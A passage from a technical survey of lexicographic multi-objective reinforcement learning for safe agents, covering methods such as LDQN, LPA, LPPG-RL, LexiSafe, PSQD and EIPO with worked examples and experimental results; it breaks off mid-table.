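Skalse and colleagues tested three lexicographic learners: LDQN, which estimates Q-values with a neural network, and LA2C and LPPO, which are versions of A2C and PPO. All three were trained to minimize a safety cost first and maximize reward second. The researchers compared them with methods whose limits they set in advance. RCPO limits the expected cost, AproPO keeps both reward and cost within given ranges, and VaR_AC limits the probability of a high cost. They ran each method ten times on each task.

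In CartSafe, a cart balances a pole and incurs a cost when it leaves a safe region. All methods except VaR_AC learned fairly safe policies. Among these, LDQN earned the most reward, about as much as algorithms that ignored the cost. LA2C and LPPO earned the least because they reduced the cost more aggressively. In a separate test, LDQN's performance changed only gradually as its tolerance was varied between 0 and 1.

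GridNav is a large grid with a goal and some unsafe squares, and a random push moves the agent one time in ten. LDQN was the safest method but earned no reward. LA2C and LPPO earned the most reward and were about as safe as RCPO and VaR_AC. AproPO did poorly on both reward and safety.

In Intersection, a car must cross a junction in dense traffic. It receives a reward of 10 for reaching its destination and a cost of 1 for each collision. Cars trained with every method had about as many collisions as a car acting at random, but they learned to reach the destination more often. Skalse and colleagues describe this as failing gracefully, because the agent still improves on the second objective when the first is too hard.

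Ranking safety first protects it only to the extent that the agent has learned which actions are safe. When Q1 is too inaccurate to tell dangerous actions from safe ones, they all appear to be within tolerance, and the agent is free to pursue its destination. A designer would probably prefer a car that stays out of a junction until it can predict collisions.

The comparison with the other methods is also limited because differences in cost and reward partly reflect different goals. Costs of 2 and 10 both satisfy a cost limit of 10, whereas a lexicographic learner is trained to reduce the cost further.

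### A learner that stops beside its goal

*Thresholded Lexicographic Ordered Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning* (Tercan and Prabhu, 2024) shows that Q-learning can fail badly when tolerances are large enough to be useful, even if every Q-value is correct.

In the simplest example, an agent in a maze has to reach a goal two squares above its starting point, with a bad tile in between. It can cross the tile and arrive in two moves, or go around it in four. Reaching the goal has top priority and earns a reward of 1, and avoiding the tile comes second. A sensible agent would accept the short delay and go around.

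Suppose γ = 0.95. At the start, moving onto the tile has a Q-value of 0.95 and beginning the detour has 0.95³ ≈ 0.857, so the tolerance must be at least 0.093 to permit the detour. The detour brings the agent to a square beside the goal. From there, entering the goal has a value of 1, and walking into the outer wall has a value of 0.95, because the agent stays in place and can still enter on its next move. The shortfall is 0.05, so the tolerance permits walking into the wall too. Neither action touches a bad tile, so the second objective does not distinguish between them. The agent may bump into the wall at every step and never reach the goal.

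This happens because losses accumulate, as Tang and colleagues found in treatment decisions. On the next step the agent faces the same choice and may waste another move. The bound from planning is too loose to prevent this, since a tolerance of 0.093 per action allows a total loss of up to 0.093/0.05 = 1.86, which is more than the goal is worth.

A single tolerance can permit the detour and exclude the wall only if γ is below about 0.62. A discount factor that low reduces a reward five steps away to less than a tenth of its value, which is far too steep a discount for most tasks.

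A fixed threshold, which Gábor and colleagues used, fails in a different way. With discounting and a threshold of 1, only the final move into the goal reaches the threshold, so in every other state the agent takes the fastest route and ignores the tile. Without discounting, every action has a value of 1, so the agent has no reason to reach the goal. Thresholds also cause problems when the top-ranked reward arrives along the way instead of at the end, as safety costs usually do. Vamplew and colleagues showed in 2011 that the learner doesn't take into account the reward it has already received.

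Another problem appears in a longer maze with four rows of bad tiles, where avoiding any row takes two extra moves. The first and last rows have a penalty of 5 and the middle two a penalty of 4, so an agent with limited time should avoid the first and last rows and cross the middle two. But because of discounting, the same delay causes a larger shortfall near the goal. At γ = 0.95, the shortfall is 0.093 for avoiding the last row and only 0.084 for avoiding the third. Any per-state tolerance that lets the agent avoid the last row therefore also lets it avoid the third, and it does. A return-level tolerance would let the agent choose where to use its limited time, but a uniform per-state tolerance does not.

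Tercan and Prabhu point out that Skalse and colleagues avoid these failures by requiring a very small τ, which leaves almost no room to improve the second objective. Tercan and Prabhu also tried a fix in which the agent learns the value of what it will actually do next instead of assuming optimal behavior, but in their experiments the policy then kept switching back and forth.

### Steering one gradient away from another

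Tercan and Prabhu's main remedy is to change the policy's parameters directly instead of choosing actions by Q-value. Their Lexicographic Projection Algorithm (LPA) raises the top objective until it reaches a threshold the designer set. It then works on the next objective, adjusting each step to avoid harming the ones already satisfied.

Suppose a policy has two parameters, and the gradient is (1, 0) for safety and (−1, 1) for delivery. A step along the delivery gradient would reduce safety because it lowers the first parameter. Removing the part that conflicts with safety leaves (0, 1). This direction is perpendicular to the safety gradient, so an infinitely small step along it improves delivery without changing safety.

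But real steps have finite length, so safety can still fall if it curves downward in that direction. LPA therefore keeps the angle between the step and the safety gradient to at most 90° − Δ. With Δ = 10°, the direction in the example tilts to about (0.17, 0.98), which slightly improves safety and leaves a margin for error. In an optional version, LPA stops protecting an objective while it is above its threshold, so the agent can let it fall toward the threshold to improve lower-ranked objectives.

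Tercan and Prabhu prove that with small enough steps, LPA never lowers a satisfied objective while it improves the next one. The proof assumes that every objective is a smooth, concave function of the parameters with a single peak, which the return of a neural-network policy usually is not.

In practice, LPA was unreliable. When avoiding bad tiles was the top priority, 7 of 10 training runs produced a policy that succeeded in 90% of episodes. When reaching the goal came first, as in the example above, only 4 of 10 runs did. In a third test, the agent searched a tree of depth five for a fruit with a given mix of six nutrients. Thresholded Q-learning and plain right-angle projection did not find the fruit. LPA found it with a suitable Δ, so Δ is another parameter to tune.

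Qiu and colleagues returned to right-angle projection in LPPG-RL and tried to remove the tuning. If gi is the gradient of objective i, they require the update direction d to satisfy

gi · d ≥ −εi

for every higher-ranked objective, with εi normally zero. Among the directions that qualify, the algorithm chooses the one closest to the gradient of the objective it is trying to improve. To find it, LPPG-RL uses Dykstra's method, which projects onto one constraint after another and keeps track of the corrections until the direction settles. With three objectives this took 0.9 milliseconds, compared with 18 for the fastest general-purpose solver in the test. The advantage had disappeared by about 100 goals.

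Unlike the tolerances discussed so far, the tolerance εi applies to a single update. A positive εi lets objective i fall slightly at every update, and these losses can add up over thousands of updates. With εi = 0, the method is meant to keep each objective at the level it has reached, even if that is far from its optimum.

Sometimes no update direction satisfies all the constraints, or a high-ranked objective stops improving because the updates are always perpendicular to its gradient. LPPG-RL therefore picks one objective at random for each update and improves it subject to those ranked above it. If no direction satisfies these constraints, it moves up the ranking until one does. Qiu and colleagues call this "subproblem exploration", although it varies which objective is improved rather than the agent's actions.

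They prove convergence to a local or global lexicographic optimum if the step size is at most 2(gi · d)/(Li‖d‖²) for each objective, where Li measures how sharply the objective curves. But when objectives conflict, projection usually makes gi · d zero, as in the example with (0, 1), so the largest step the condition allows is also zero. The theorem then does not guarantee that a nonzero step will preserve the higher-ranked objective, a problem that Tercan and Prabhu's extra angle addresses.

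Qiu and colleagues tested LPPG-RL in a square area with an obstacle between the start and the goal. The agent's priorities were, in order, to stay inside the boundary, avoid the obstacle and reach the goal. Another version had two ranked goals. The table gives average returns over ten training runs of a million steps each. A 0 in the obstacle columns means the agent stayed clear of the obstacle.

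| Method | One goal: obstacle | One goal: goal | Two goals: obstacle | Two goals: first goal | Two goals: second goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LPPG-RL | 0 | 427 | 0 | 587 | 459 |
| LPPG-RL without subproblem exploration | −12 | 704 | 0 | 199 | 604 |
| LPA | −19 | 714 | 0 | 631 | 246 |
| LPPO | −20 | 740 | −10 | 753 | 382 |

With one goal, only the full method avoided the obstacle, but it gave up much of the goal reward. Without subproblem exploration, the agent did better on the second-ranked goal than on the first. The weak results of LPA and LPPO may be partly due to their settings, since Qiu and colleagues describe both as sensitive to tuning.

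In a harder test, a simulated humanoid had three objectives, in order of priority: staying upright, moving forward and saving energy. LPPG-RL moved forward more than ordinary PPO trained on a weighted sum of the objectives (108 against 62) and used less effort (16 against 27), but scored slightly lower on staying upright (543 against 571). The difference in staying upright is within the variation between runs. Qiu and colleagues attribute it to subproblem exploration, which devotes only part of the training to that objective.

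LPPG-RL also does not protect the agent during training, because an update that does not worsen safety can still leave an unsafe policy unsafe. In the one-goal task, after 10,000 steps (at least 100 episodes), the agent was still heading for the goal straight through the obstacle and outside the boundary. It did not find a route around the obstacle until some point between 30,000 and 80,000 steps.

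### Limiting the total loss during learning

Convergence theorems describe the final policy but not how much the agent loses on the way. Xue, Bu and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-objective Linear Reinforcement Learning with Lexicographic Rewards*, bound that loss. They measure the agent's regret relative to the best lexicographic policy, summed over K episodes of H steps each. For objective i, they prove that regret grows no faster than

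(1 + λ + … + λ^(i−1)) · √(d²H⁴K)

apart from constants and logarithmic factors. Here λ is no longer a Lagrange multiplier but a measure of how strongly the objectives conflict, and d is the number of features that describe a state and action. For the top objective the factor in front is 1. Because the total grows with the square root of K, the average loss per episode approaches zero.

Their algorithm explores more selectively than one that sometimes acts at random. In each state, it starts with all actions and an uncertainty threshold of ½. If an action's uncertainty is above the threshold, the agent takes that action to gather more data. Otherwise, it goes through the objectives in order of priority and eliminates actions whose estimated values are too far below the best. It then halves the threshold and repeats this with the remaining actions. Once the uncertainty of all remaining actions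 is low enough, it chooses one of them at random.

The margin for elimination shrinks as the estimates improve, so it allows for statistical error rather than expressing how much safety the designer is willing to give up. The delivery robot would still cut through some groups at first, because it would not yet have learned the result. But cutting through is so much worse than waiting that fairly rough estimates would be enough to eliminate it. The robot would need more data to distinguish going around from waiting.

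The proof by Xue and colleagues relies on two strong assumptions. The first is that rewards and transition probabilities are linear functions of known features. The second is that an action can gain at most λ on a lower-ranked objective for each unit it loses on the objectives above. For the robot, going around gains 3 in delivery for a loss of 0.4 in safety, so λ must be at least 7.5. That is also the weight on safety above which a weighted sum makes the robot wait. The two thresholds match because, with two objectives, the second assumption implies that the top-ranked action also maximizes λ·Q1 + Q2. The algorithm needs λ as an input, and a designer who knows λ could use it as the weight in an ordinary sum.

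The bound also becomes informative only after many episodes. Any finite environment fits the linear form if each state-action pair has its own feature, so an environment the size of the frozen lake, with 16 squares and four directions, would have 64 features. If episodes last 20 steps and constants and logarithms are ignored, the bound takes about 1.6 million episodes to fall below the largest loss possible with rewards between 0 and 1. Until then, the theorem does not rule out an agent that fails in every episode. If the linear form is only an approximation, the bound has another term proportional to K, so the average loss may never reach zero.

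### Learning from recorded data

An agent that learns only from existing records cannot cause new harm during training. *LexiSafe* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) applies a ranking of objectives in this setting. The records may contain both safe and unsafe behavior, and the agent has to learn which parts to copy.

LexiSafe trains one policy in two phases. In the first, it imitates the recorded actions but gives more weight to those with a lower expected cost than is typical in their state. In the second, it gives more weight to actions that earn more reward. It also penalizes cost, and raises the penalty when the estimated cost exceeds a budget κ. In both phases the policy has to stay close to the recorded behavior, because the agent can't check its estimates for actions that weren't recorded. If there are several safety costs, LexiSafe adds a phase for each, in order of importance.

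The second phase requires only that the expected cost stay below the budget κ, so the agent may raise it above the lowest value reached in the first phase to gain more reward. The final problem is therefore a constrained one whose limit the designer chooses, and the ranking mainly determines the order of training.

Yang and colleagues tested the single-cost version of LexiSafe on 12 simulated tasks, mostly involving robots that run or drive in circles, with 250 evaluation episodes per task. LexiSafe and two of the five comparison methods, FISOR and LSPC-O, kept their average cost within the limit in every task. LexiSafe earned slightly more reward than LSPC-O, averaging 0.79 against 0.77 in one group of tasks and 0.61 against 0.54 in the other. It also incurred more cost, at 65% of the limit against 15% in the first group and 50% against 23% in the second, so a designer who wants the cost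 as low as possible might prefer LSPC-O.

In a simulated driving task with separate costs for crashes and speeding, LexiSafe first brought the higher-ranked cost under its limit, then the other cost, and only then increased the reward. It did this whichever cost was ranked higher. A weighted sum did not produce a satisfactory policy at any crash weight tested, from 10 to 5,000.

Yang and colleagues also prove that the policy's cost at the end of the first phase exceeds κ by at most an amount inversely proportional to the square root of the number of records, so halving this bound takes four times as much data. A separate theorem bounds how far the final policy's reward is from the optimum, but neither theorem bounds the final policy's cost. The amount of data required grows with the fourth power of 1/(1 − γ). This factor is 1.6 billion at the discount factor of 0.995 used in the experiments,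 which reflects the looseness of the bound more than the amount of data the method needs.

Both theorems assume that the records cover every situation the learned policy will reach, which Yang and colleagues acknowledge is difficult to verify. If no recorded robot ever took the other corridor, LexiSafe cannot learn from the records whether that corridor is safe, and someone would have to try it to find out.

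## Prioritized soft Q-decomposition: exploring only among near-optimal actions

The lexicographic Q-learner of Skalse and colleagues has to keep taking random actions, including ones it has already learned are dangerous. Prioritized soft Q-decomposition (PSQD), which Rietz and colleagues presented at the machine learning conference ICLR in 2024, avoids this by learning the objectives one at a time. The agent first learns the top-ranked objective. It then stops changing Q1 and learns the next objective using only actions from the permitted action set. Once the delivery robot has learned that cutting through a group of people is dangerous, it does not try this again while it learns to deliver faster.

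The method also handles continuous actions, such as the joint movements of a robot arm.

### Null-space control

The idea comes from robotics. A robot arm often has more joints than a task needs, so some joint movements don't affect the task. These movements make up the task's null space. A null-space controller removes the part of a lower-priority task's command that would disturb the higher-priority task.

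Suppose an arm has two joints, and its hand rises at a speed equal to the sum of the two joint speeds. If the first task is to keep the hand at a constant height, the joints have to move at equal and opposite speeds. A second task might call for joint speeds of (2, 0). Projecting this command onto the first task's null space gives (1, −1), which keeps the height constant. Tercan and Prabhu project gradients in much the same way, which changes how the policy learns. A null-space controller changes the movement itself, so it can protect the higher-ranked task from the first attempt.

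In *Safe-To-Explore State Spaces* (2018), Lundell, Krug and colleagues used this property for exploration. The designer specifies the obstacles to avoid, and the robot learns to reach for a target using only the movements that obstacle avoidance leaves free. In simulation, they ran ten trials of up to 300 attempts each. The arm hit an obstacle in four trials without the avoidance task and in none with it, but with the task it never learned to reach the target. When they also confined the hand to a plane, all ten trials succeeded, after 84 attempts on average. This constraint reduced the number of policy parameters from 747 to 98, but they also started with much less exploration noise, which may explain part of the improvement. A real ABB YuMi robot also learned to grasp a toy and a box.

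Yang, Stork and Stoyanov (2021), in *Null Space Based Efficient Reinforcement Learning with Hierarchical Safety Constraints*, followed the same approach in simulation and, to speed up learning, added a penalty for violating higher-ranked tasks.

Null-space control has two drawbacks. The designer needs a formula that relates joint movements to each task, and the controller plans only one step ahead. A robot heading for a goal behind a U-shaped obstacle therefore drives into the U and stops at the wall, because every movement toward the goal would cause a collision.

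In *Towards Task-Prioritized Policy Composition*, Rietz, Schaffernicht and colleagues (2022) proposed replacing the null space with a set of actions whose Q1 values are nearly optimal. The agent could then keep learning the second objective within this set until it found a way around the obstacle. Their formula used the slope and curvature of Q1 to set how much the second objective influenced each action, and they warned that tuning it by hand might be brittle. PSQD replaces this formula with a simple tolerance for each state.

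### Learning many good actions instead of one

If only one action is good according to Q1, the learner has little freedom to pursue the second objective. An ordinary learner that settles on waiting for groups to pass may rarely go around one, so it may never get a good estimate of how safe going around is.

Rietz and colleagues therefore use maximum-entropy reinforcement learning, which rewards randomness by adding the policy's entropy, −Σ π(a|s) ln π(a|s), to the reward. The entropy is zero when the policy always takes the same action and highest when all actions are equally likely. The best policy for this combined objective chooses each action with a probability proportional to exp(Q(s, a)), where Q is a "soft" Q-value that includes the expected entropy bonuses from later steps.

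If the delivery robot's soft safety values are 0 for waiting, −0.4 for going around and −6 for cutting through, it chooses these actions with probabilities 0.60, 0.40 and 0.0015. It therefore goes around often enough to learn that action's value.

But with the entropy bonus, Q1 no longer measures only safety. Suppose two corridors are equally safe, but one leads to a junction with three equally safe exits and the other has a single exit. The bonus at the junction can be as high as ln 3, about 1.1, which raises the first corridor's value by 1.04 with a discount factor of 0.95. A tolerance of 0.5 would then exclude the second corridor even though it is just as safe. A designer can reduce this effect by multiplying the safety reward and the tolerance by the same large number, which makes the bonus small in comparison. But the policy for the safety task then becomes less random and tries fewer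 of the near-optimal actions.

### Giving forbidden actions zero probability

For each objective i above the lowest, PSQD defines an indicator ci(s, a). It equals 1 if the action's shortfall in Qi is at most εi, and 0 otherwise. With n objectives, the combined value of an action is

Q≻(s, a) = ln c1(s, a) + … + ln cn−1(s, a) + Qn(s, a)

A permitted action has ln 1 = 0 in every term but the last, so its combined value is simply Qn. For a forbidden action, at least one term is ln 0, which counts as minus infinity. The policy is again proportional to the exponential of the value:

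π(a|s) ∝ c1(s, a) · … · cn−1(s, a) · exp(Qn(s, a))

The table applies this formula to the delivery robot, with a tolerance of 0.5. The last column shows what happens if the robot instead uses the plain sum, Q1 + Q2.

| Action | c1 | Q2 | c1 · exp(Q2) | Probability under PSQD | Probability using Q1 + Q2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | 1 | 1 | 2.7 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Go around | 1 | 4 | 54.6 | 0.95 | 0.62 |
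| Cut through | 0 | 9 | 0 | 0 | 0.34 |

Going around has the highest sum, but the robot still cuts through a third of the groups because a soft policy gives every action some probability. If the shortcut were worth 90 instead of 9, a robot using the sum would cut through almost every time, while the probabilities under PSQD would stay the same.

In Q-decomposition, which Russell and Zimdars proposed in 2003, each objective has its own Q-function, and a central arbiter adds their values to choose an action. Each Q-function has to reflect what the arbiter will do later. Otherwise, the result is what they call the "illusion of control". For instance, a delivery Q-function trained alone assumes that the robot will cut through the next group, so it overrates routes through crowded corridors. PSQD keeps the sum but replaces the higher-ranked values with the logarithms of their indicators.

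A forbidden action at a later step would also add minus infinity to the total, but the arbiter never takes one, so these future terms are all zero and the agent has to learn only Qn. By the same reasoning, Rietz and colleagues write the whole problem as a single reward, the sum of the ln ci terms and the reward for the lowest-ranked objective. The designer cannot specify this reward in advance, because the indicators depend on Q-values that the agent has not yet learned.

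### Training one objective at a time

PSQD first runs soft Q-learning on the top objective, with no restrictions on the agent's actions. This produces Q1 and a policy network that samples actions with probabilities roughly proportional to exp(Q1). PSQD then learns the second objective using only the actions allowed under Q1, the third using only those allowed under both Q1 and Q2, and so on.

When actions are continuous, the agent can't list the permitted ones and has to find them by sampling. Uniform random samples would mostly miss them when an action has many dimensions. PSQD instead draws candidates from the policies it has already learned, which concentrate on good actions. In the corridor, 99.85% of the safety policy's samples are permitted. The algorithm discards candidates that fail the test and chooses among the rest in proportion to exp(Qn), corrected for how often the policies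 generate each candidate.

The test compares each candidate's Q1 with the highest Q1, which the agent must search for. Qiu and colleagues criticize PSQD for using a computationally intensive grid search to find it. If the search misses the best action, the test becomes too lenient. For example, if the best action has a safety value of 0 but the best one the robot finds has −0.3, a tolerance of 0.5 permits actions down to −0.8 instead of −0.5.

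To update Q2, the agent needs the value of the next state, which PSQD calculates as

V2(s′) = ln Σ exp(Q2(s′, a′)), summed over the permitted actions a′

(For continuous actions, an integral replaces the sum.) For the corridor with a group in it, this gives ln(e¹ + e⁴) ≈ 4.05. If the sum included cutting through, the value would be 9.01. The restricted learner's value therefore accounts for the delay from meeting a group, so the learner may choose another route before reaching one.

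The agent can also learn all the objectives separately and combine them afterward. The combined policy stays within the permitted sets immediately, but its lower-ranked Q-values are still subject to the illusion of control. The agent then adapts these Q-values to the restrictions, either by acting in the environment or by reusing the data from the separate training. Before reusing the data, PSQD discards every step with a forbidden action.

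The objectives have to go through this adaptation in order of rank. Suppose the first objective rewards moving left, the second rewards moving right and the third rewards moving up. If the agent learns the first two separately, their sets of permitted actions may not overlap, leaving none for the third. After adaptation, Q2 rates only actions the first objective permits, so the sets always overlap.

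### What the convergence theorem covers

Rietz and colleagues prove that repeated updates of this kind converge to the values of the best soft policy within the permitted set. If two estimates of the Q-function differ by at most x in every state and action, they differ by at most γx after one update. With γ = 0.95, 90 updates reduce any initial error to less than 1% of its original size.

The proof applies to a table of values with finitely many permitted actions, where each round updates every entry exactly. For continuous actions, PSQD approximates the updates with neural networks, and the proof no longer applies.

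The theorem also takes the permitted set as given. It shows that the agent will learn to deliver as well as possible within that set, but not that the set is safe or that the agent can learn Q1 without causing harm. Losses within the tolerance can still add up over many steps, as they do in planning with slack.

### Getting out of a dead end

The first experiments use a simulated square, 20 units on a side, with a goal area along the top edge and a ∩-shaped obstacle in the way. The agent starts at a random position and moves one unit per step. Its top-priority objective is to avoid the obstacle, with a penalty of up to 1 per step near it and at least 10 per step inside it. Its second objective is to reach the goal area, with a penalty of 5 per step outside it.

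Rietz and colleagues first trained on the two objectives separately and combined the results without adaptation. The agent never hit the obstacle, but from some starting positions in the middle it drove up into the ∩ and got stuck under the closed top, much as a null-space controller would, because its goal values were still those of an agent that could drive straight through.

Adaptation solved this by lowering the goal values inside the ∩, and the agent learned to leave through the open bottom and drive around. Its average return then about matched that of RRT, a standard path-planning algorithm. Adapting from stored data worked as well as adapting through new trials.

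Adapting with stored data avoids new risks, but the agent collected that data while learning to reach the goal without restrictions. Driving through the obstacle does no damage in a simulation, but a physical robot that gathered its data this way could crash many times before PSQD discarded the records of those crashes.

Rietz and colleagues then added a third objective, reaching the right side of the square. The agent went up first and then right when the top goal ranked above the right-side goal, and right first and then up when the order was reversed.

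### Comparison with other learners

Rietz and colleagues compared PSQD with five alternatives on the same obstacle course:

- Soft actor-critic (SAC), a standard maximum-entropy algorithm, and PPO, each with an extra term that kept the new policy close to the one for obstacle avoidance.
- A version of PSQD that subtracted 100 from the reward for each forbidden action instead of ruling the action out.
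- Two methods that learned both objectives at the same time and added their Q-values, one with the illusion of control and one without it.

PSQD, its penalty version, SAC and PPO all learned near-optimal obstacle avoidance before starting on the second objective. Only PSQD then had no collisions while learning to reach the goal. Some of the others scored higher on the second objective, but only because they took the shorter route through the obstacle.

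The penalty version is the most informative comparison because it used the same Q1 and the same test for forbidden actions. In that version, the agent has to take forbidden actions to learn about the penalty, and may later find that they increase its return despite the penalty. A single penalty of 100 reduces the return by no more than 20 steps outside the goal area do. Ruling out the forbidden actions avoids both problems.

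However, the comparison does not include a strong competing method. Rietz and colleagues adapted the alternatives themselves because they considered PSQD the first lexicographic method for continuous actions. They did not test Skalse and colleagues' LPPO, which Qiu and colleagues later ran on a continuous navigation task, or a method with a fixed limit on expected cost. Qiu and colleagues did not include PSQD in their experiments, so neither paper shows which of the two methods handles obstacles better.

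A second experiment used a simulated Franka Emika Panda robot arm with nine-dimensional actions. The top-priority objective gave a penalty of 10 whenever any joint was inside a forbidden block of space. The second objective rewarded the arm for moving its tip close to a target, with a bonus of 100 for reaching it. PSQD kept the arm out of the block even without adaptation, and adaptation considerably improved its performance. When Rietz and colleagues added the two Q-functions instead, the arm moved through the block.

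This shows that drawing candidates from learned policies can work with nine-dimensional actions. But the positions of the block and the target were fixed, so the experiment did not test whether Q1 remains reliable when obstacles move.

### Setting the tolerance by hand

Rietz and colleagues also varied the tolerance on the obstacle course, with five training runs for each value. The agent had already learned to avoid the obstacle and was learning from scratch to reach the goal.

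| Tolerance ε | Avoiding the obstacle | Reaching the goal |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 0.1 or 0.25 | Near-optimal | No improvement |
| 0.63 or 1.58 | Near-optimal | Considerable improvement |
| 3.98, 10 or 100 | High collision costs | Optimal |

The useful range of tolerances was fairly narrow. A tolerance of 0.25 was too strict for the agent to make progress, and a tolerance of 4 let it drive through the obstacle.

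The collisions at a tolerance of 3.98 are surprising, because the reward is about 10 lower for a step into the obstacle than for a step that stays just outside. If Q1 were exact and the discount factor close to 1, this tolerance should have ruled out such a step. The learned Q1 may have underestimated the collision penalty or been distorted by the entropy bonus. A designer who calculated the tolerance from the rewards alone could therefore have chosen an unsafe value.

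Rietz and colleagues acknowledge that suitable tolerances can be hard to estimate. They recommend inspecting the learned Q1 in important states and choosing a tolerance that excludes the undesired actions. When an action has too many dimensions to plot, the designer can estimate the range of Q1 from samples. This works well in the robot's corridor because a wide range of tolerances is suitable. But the same tolerance applies in all states, and the designer can inspect only some of them. A tolerance of 0.5 would permit the robot to brush against a person in a doorway if that action had a shortfall of 0.45.

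Rietz and colleagues also argue that a lexicographic problem does not depend on the scale of its rewards. Qiu and colleagues object that PSQD can fail when the objectives' Q-values have different scales. Both are partly right, because the permitted set depends on the scale of the safety reward but not on that of the delivery reward. Differences in scale are therefore harmless if the designer sets each tolerance in the units of its own Q-function, but using a single tolerance for all objectives would cause problems.

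A percentage tolerance, which *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* suggests as an option, would adjust to the scale, but it depends on the reference point. The robot's best safety value is 0, so any percentage of it leaves no tolerance.

### Learning Q1 without protection

Rietz and colleagues describe PSQD as a framework for safe learning and exploration, but the protection starts only when the agent learns the second objective. In their conference slides, they explicitly assume that the agent already has a learned Q1.

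Before it has a useful Q1, the delivery robot can't tell the three actions apart. If all its estimates start at zero, it cuts through one group in three under a soft policy. Even when the estimates are correct, it still cuts through about one group in 675 while it trains on safety alone, because the entropy bonus rewards trying every action. It stops completely only when training on the second objective begins.

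The designer could train Q1 in a simulator, as Rietz and colleagues did, or from existing records. The robot can then begin real-world training with a permitted set already in place. The robot's safety depends on how well the simulator or records represent the real environment. Null-space control avoids this stage by using a formula from the designer, so it is better suited to tasks where the geometry is known, such as keeping an arm away from a wall. No such formula is available for the behavior of people in a corridor.

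### When the learned safety values are wrong

Suppose the robot has rarely met groups of people and estimates Q1 for cutting through them as −0.3 instead of −6. The action is now permitted, and because it is also the fastest, the robot chooses it 99.3% of the time. Such errors are especially harmful because the robot favors the permitted action that best serves the second objective, and a dangerous shortcut whose Q1 is overestimated often serves it best.

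Neural networks make such errors more likely. Rietz and colleagues note, in discussing conflicting objectives, that deep Q-learning tends to overestimate values. The robot may also reach states during the second stage that it seldom saw in the first. While it is learning only to avoid obstacles, it has little reason to spend time near them. Once it also has to move quickly, it will pass as close to them as its tolerance permits.

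PSQD also does not learn from the resulting accidents, even if the robot hits people repeatedly, because Q1 stays frozen while the agent learns the second objective. A designer could let Q1 keep learning, but the permitted set would then change while the agent was learning Q2, and the convergence theorem assumes a fixed set. The agent never retries a safe action that Q1 wrongly forbids, so those errors persist too.

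A stricter tolerance helps if the size of the error is known. If every estimate of Q1 is within e of the true value, the agent can underestimate an action's shortfall by up to 2e, because it may underestimate the value of the best action and overestimate the value of the chosen one. To guarantee a true shortfall of at most ε, the agent must use a threshold of ε − 2e. With a tolerance of 0.5 and errors of up to 0.05, the threshold is 0.4. Going around has a true shortfall of 0.4, but its estimated shortfall could be as high as 0.5, so even these small errors might force the robot to wait. In practice, the largest error of a neural network over all states and actions is rarely known.

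In their earlier proposal, Rietz and colleagues claimed that even a second objective directly opposed to the first could not violate the first's constraint. This is true of each individual action if Q1 is correct. But such an objective would use up the whole tolerance at every step, so the robot could eventually lose more safety than it would by cutting through one group.

Later methods handle uncertain estimates more directly. *COP-Q* (2026) trains robot controllers with an ordered pair of Q-values, safety before reward, and estimates them conservatively in a way that favors safety. When unsafe events end the episode, the policy maximizes the sum of the two values, so the priority depends on the estimates and no action is excluded outright. Wendl and colleagues use a pessimistic estimate of future cost and switch to a known policy when that estimate reaches the limit. This lets them prove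 that every episode satisfies the limit with high probability, but only if their model's uncertainty estimates are correct. PSQD has no comparable margin for uncertainty. Safety critics, which predict future failures, also depend on a learned estimate.

Another option is to rank the robot's planned movements directly, as *Steering Generative Robot Policies with Lexicographic Preferences* (2026) does for policies that produce movements by gradually refining random noise. The method leaves the trained policy unchanged and has it generate several candidate sequences of actions. It adjusts each candidate without sacrificing a higher-ranked objective to a lower one, then uses the same ranking to choose which candidate the robot carries out. It scores each objective on the path that the robot, or an object it carries, would follow, so a designer can add a new restriction without first training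 a Q1 for it. But a candidate covers only a fixed number of steps, so the best-ranked one could still lead into a dead end beyond them.

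## Curiosity and diversity under a task-return constraint

In the methods so far, the lower-priority objective was usually a second task, such as making deliveries quickly. It can also be exploration itself, or variety in how an agent performs its task, and the return to protect is then the task return. The methods in this group constrain the expected return of a whole policy instead of screening individual actions, and they train a second policy to find out how high that return should be.

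### How a curiosity bonus distorts the result

Random trial and error works badly when rewards are rare. In the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge*, the player must climb ladders and jump over an enemy before scoring any points, and an agent acting at random rarely gets that far. A common remedy is a curiosity bonus, an extra reward for reaching unfamiliar states. In random network distillation (RND), one neural network learns to predict the output of another, whose weights are random and fixed. The first network predicts poorly on screens unlike those it has trained on, so its error can serve as the bonus.

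The agent then maximizes the task reward plus a weighted bonus. Chen, Hong and colleagues (2022) explain in *Redeeming Intrinsic Rewards via Constrained Optimization* that the best policy for this sum may not be the best for the task. They built a small maze with a goal at the top and a corridor at the bottom. Objects in the corridor appeared in new places every episode, so the corridor never became familiar. An agent with the RND bonus was drawn to the corridor and earned less task reward than an agent without a bonus.

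A smaller weight on the curiosity bonus reduces distraction from the task but also reduces exploration. The right weight depends on the game and may change during training, since an agent needs more curiosity before it has found any reward than afterward.

### Requiring the optimal task return

Chen and colleagues' method, extrinsic-intrinsic policy optimization (EIPO), keeps the bonus but constrains the task return. It aims to maximize

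J_task(π) + J_bonus(π), subject to J_task(π) = J_task*

where J_task* is the best achievable task return. This is a lexicographic order with zero tolerance, so in an exact solution, curiosity would only decide between equally good ways of performing the task.

To enforce the constraint, EIPO trains a "mixed" policy on (1 + λ) times the task reward plus the bonus, where λ is a Lagrange multiplier. Because J_task* is unknown, EIPO also trains a second policy on the task reward alone and uses its return as an estimate. It updates the multiplier by

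λ ← λ − β · (J_task(mixed policy) − J_task(task policy))

where β is a step size, so λ rises when the mixed policy falls behind the task policy.

EIPO alternates between two training stages, switching when the current one stops making progress. In one stage, the mixed policy plays and the task policy learns from the recorded games, so it can pick up successes that curiosity led to. In the other, the task policy plays and the mixed policy learns.

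In *Montezuma's Revenge*, both policies start with a return of about zero, so the constraint holds at first and the bonus steers the agent. Once the task policy learns to score, the mixed policy has to match its return. In the maze, λ fell until the agent began to find the goal and rose later in training.

Learning from another policy's games works only if the two policies behave similarly, so EIPO limits how far they can diverge in an update. Its estimate of the optimum is also only as good as the task policy, a weakness it shares with the multiplier method of Skalse and colleagues.

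### Results on Atari games

Chen and colleagues tested EIPO with the RND bonus on 61 Atari games, with at least five training runs per game. They estimated the probability that a random run of one method beats a random run of another on the same game. Ordinary RND beat an agent without a bonus with probability 0.49, and EIPO beat the same agent with probability 0.65. EIPO's probability of beating a version of RND that gradually reduced the bonus was 0.59.

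The average scores in five of the games show how much the effect varies:

| Game | Task reward only | RND | EIPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Montezuma's Revenge | 0.2 | 2,280 | 2,485 |
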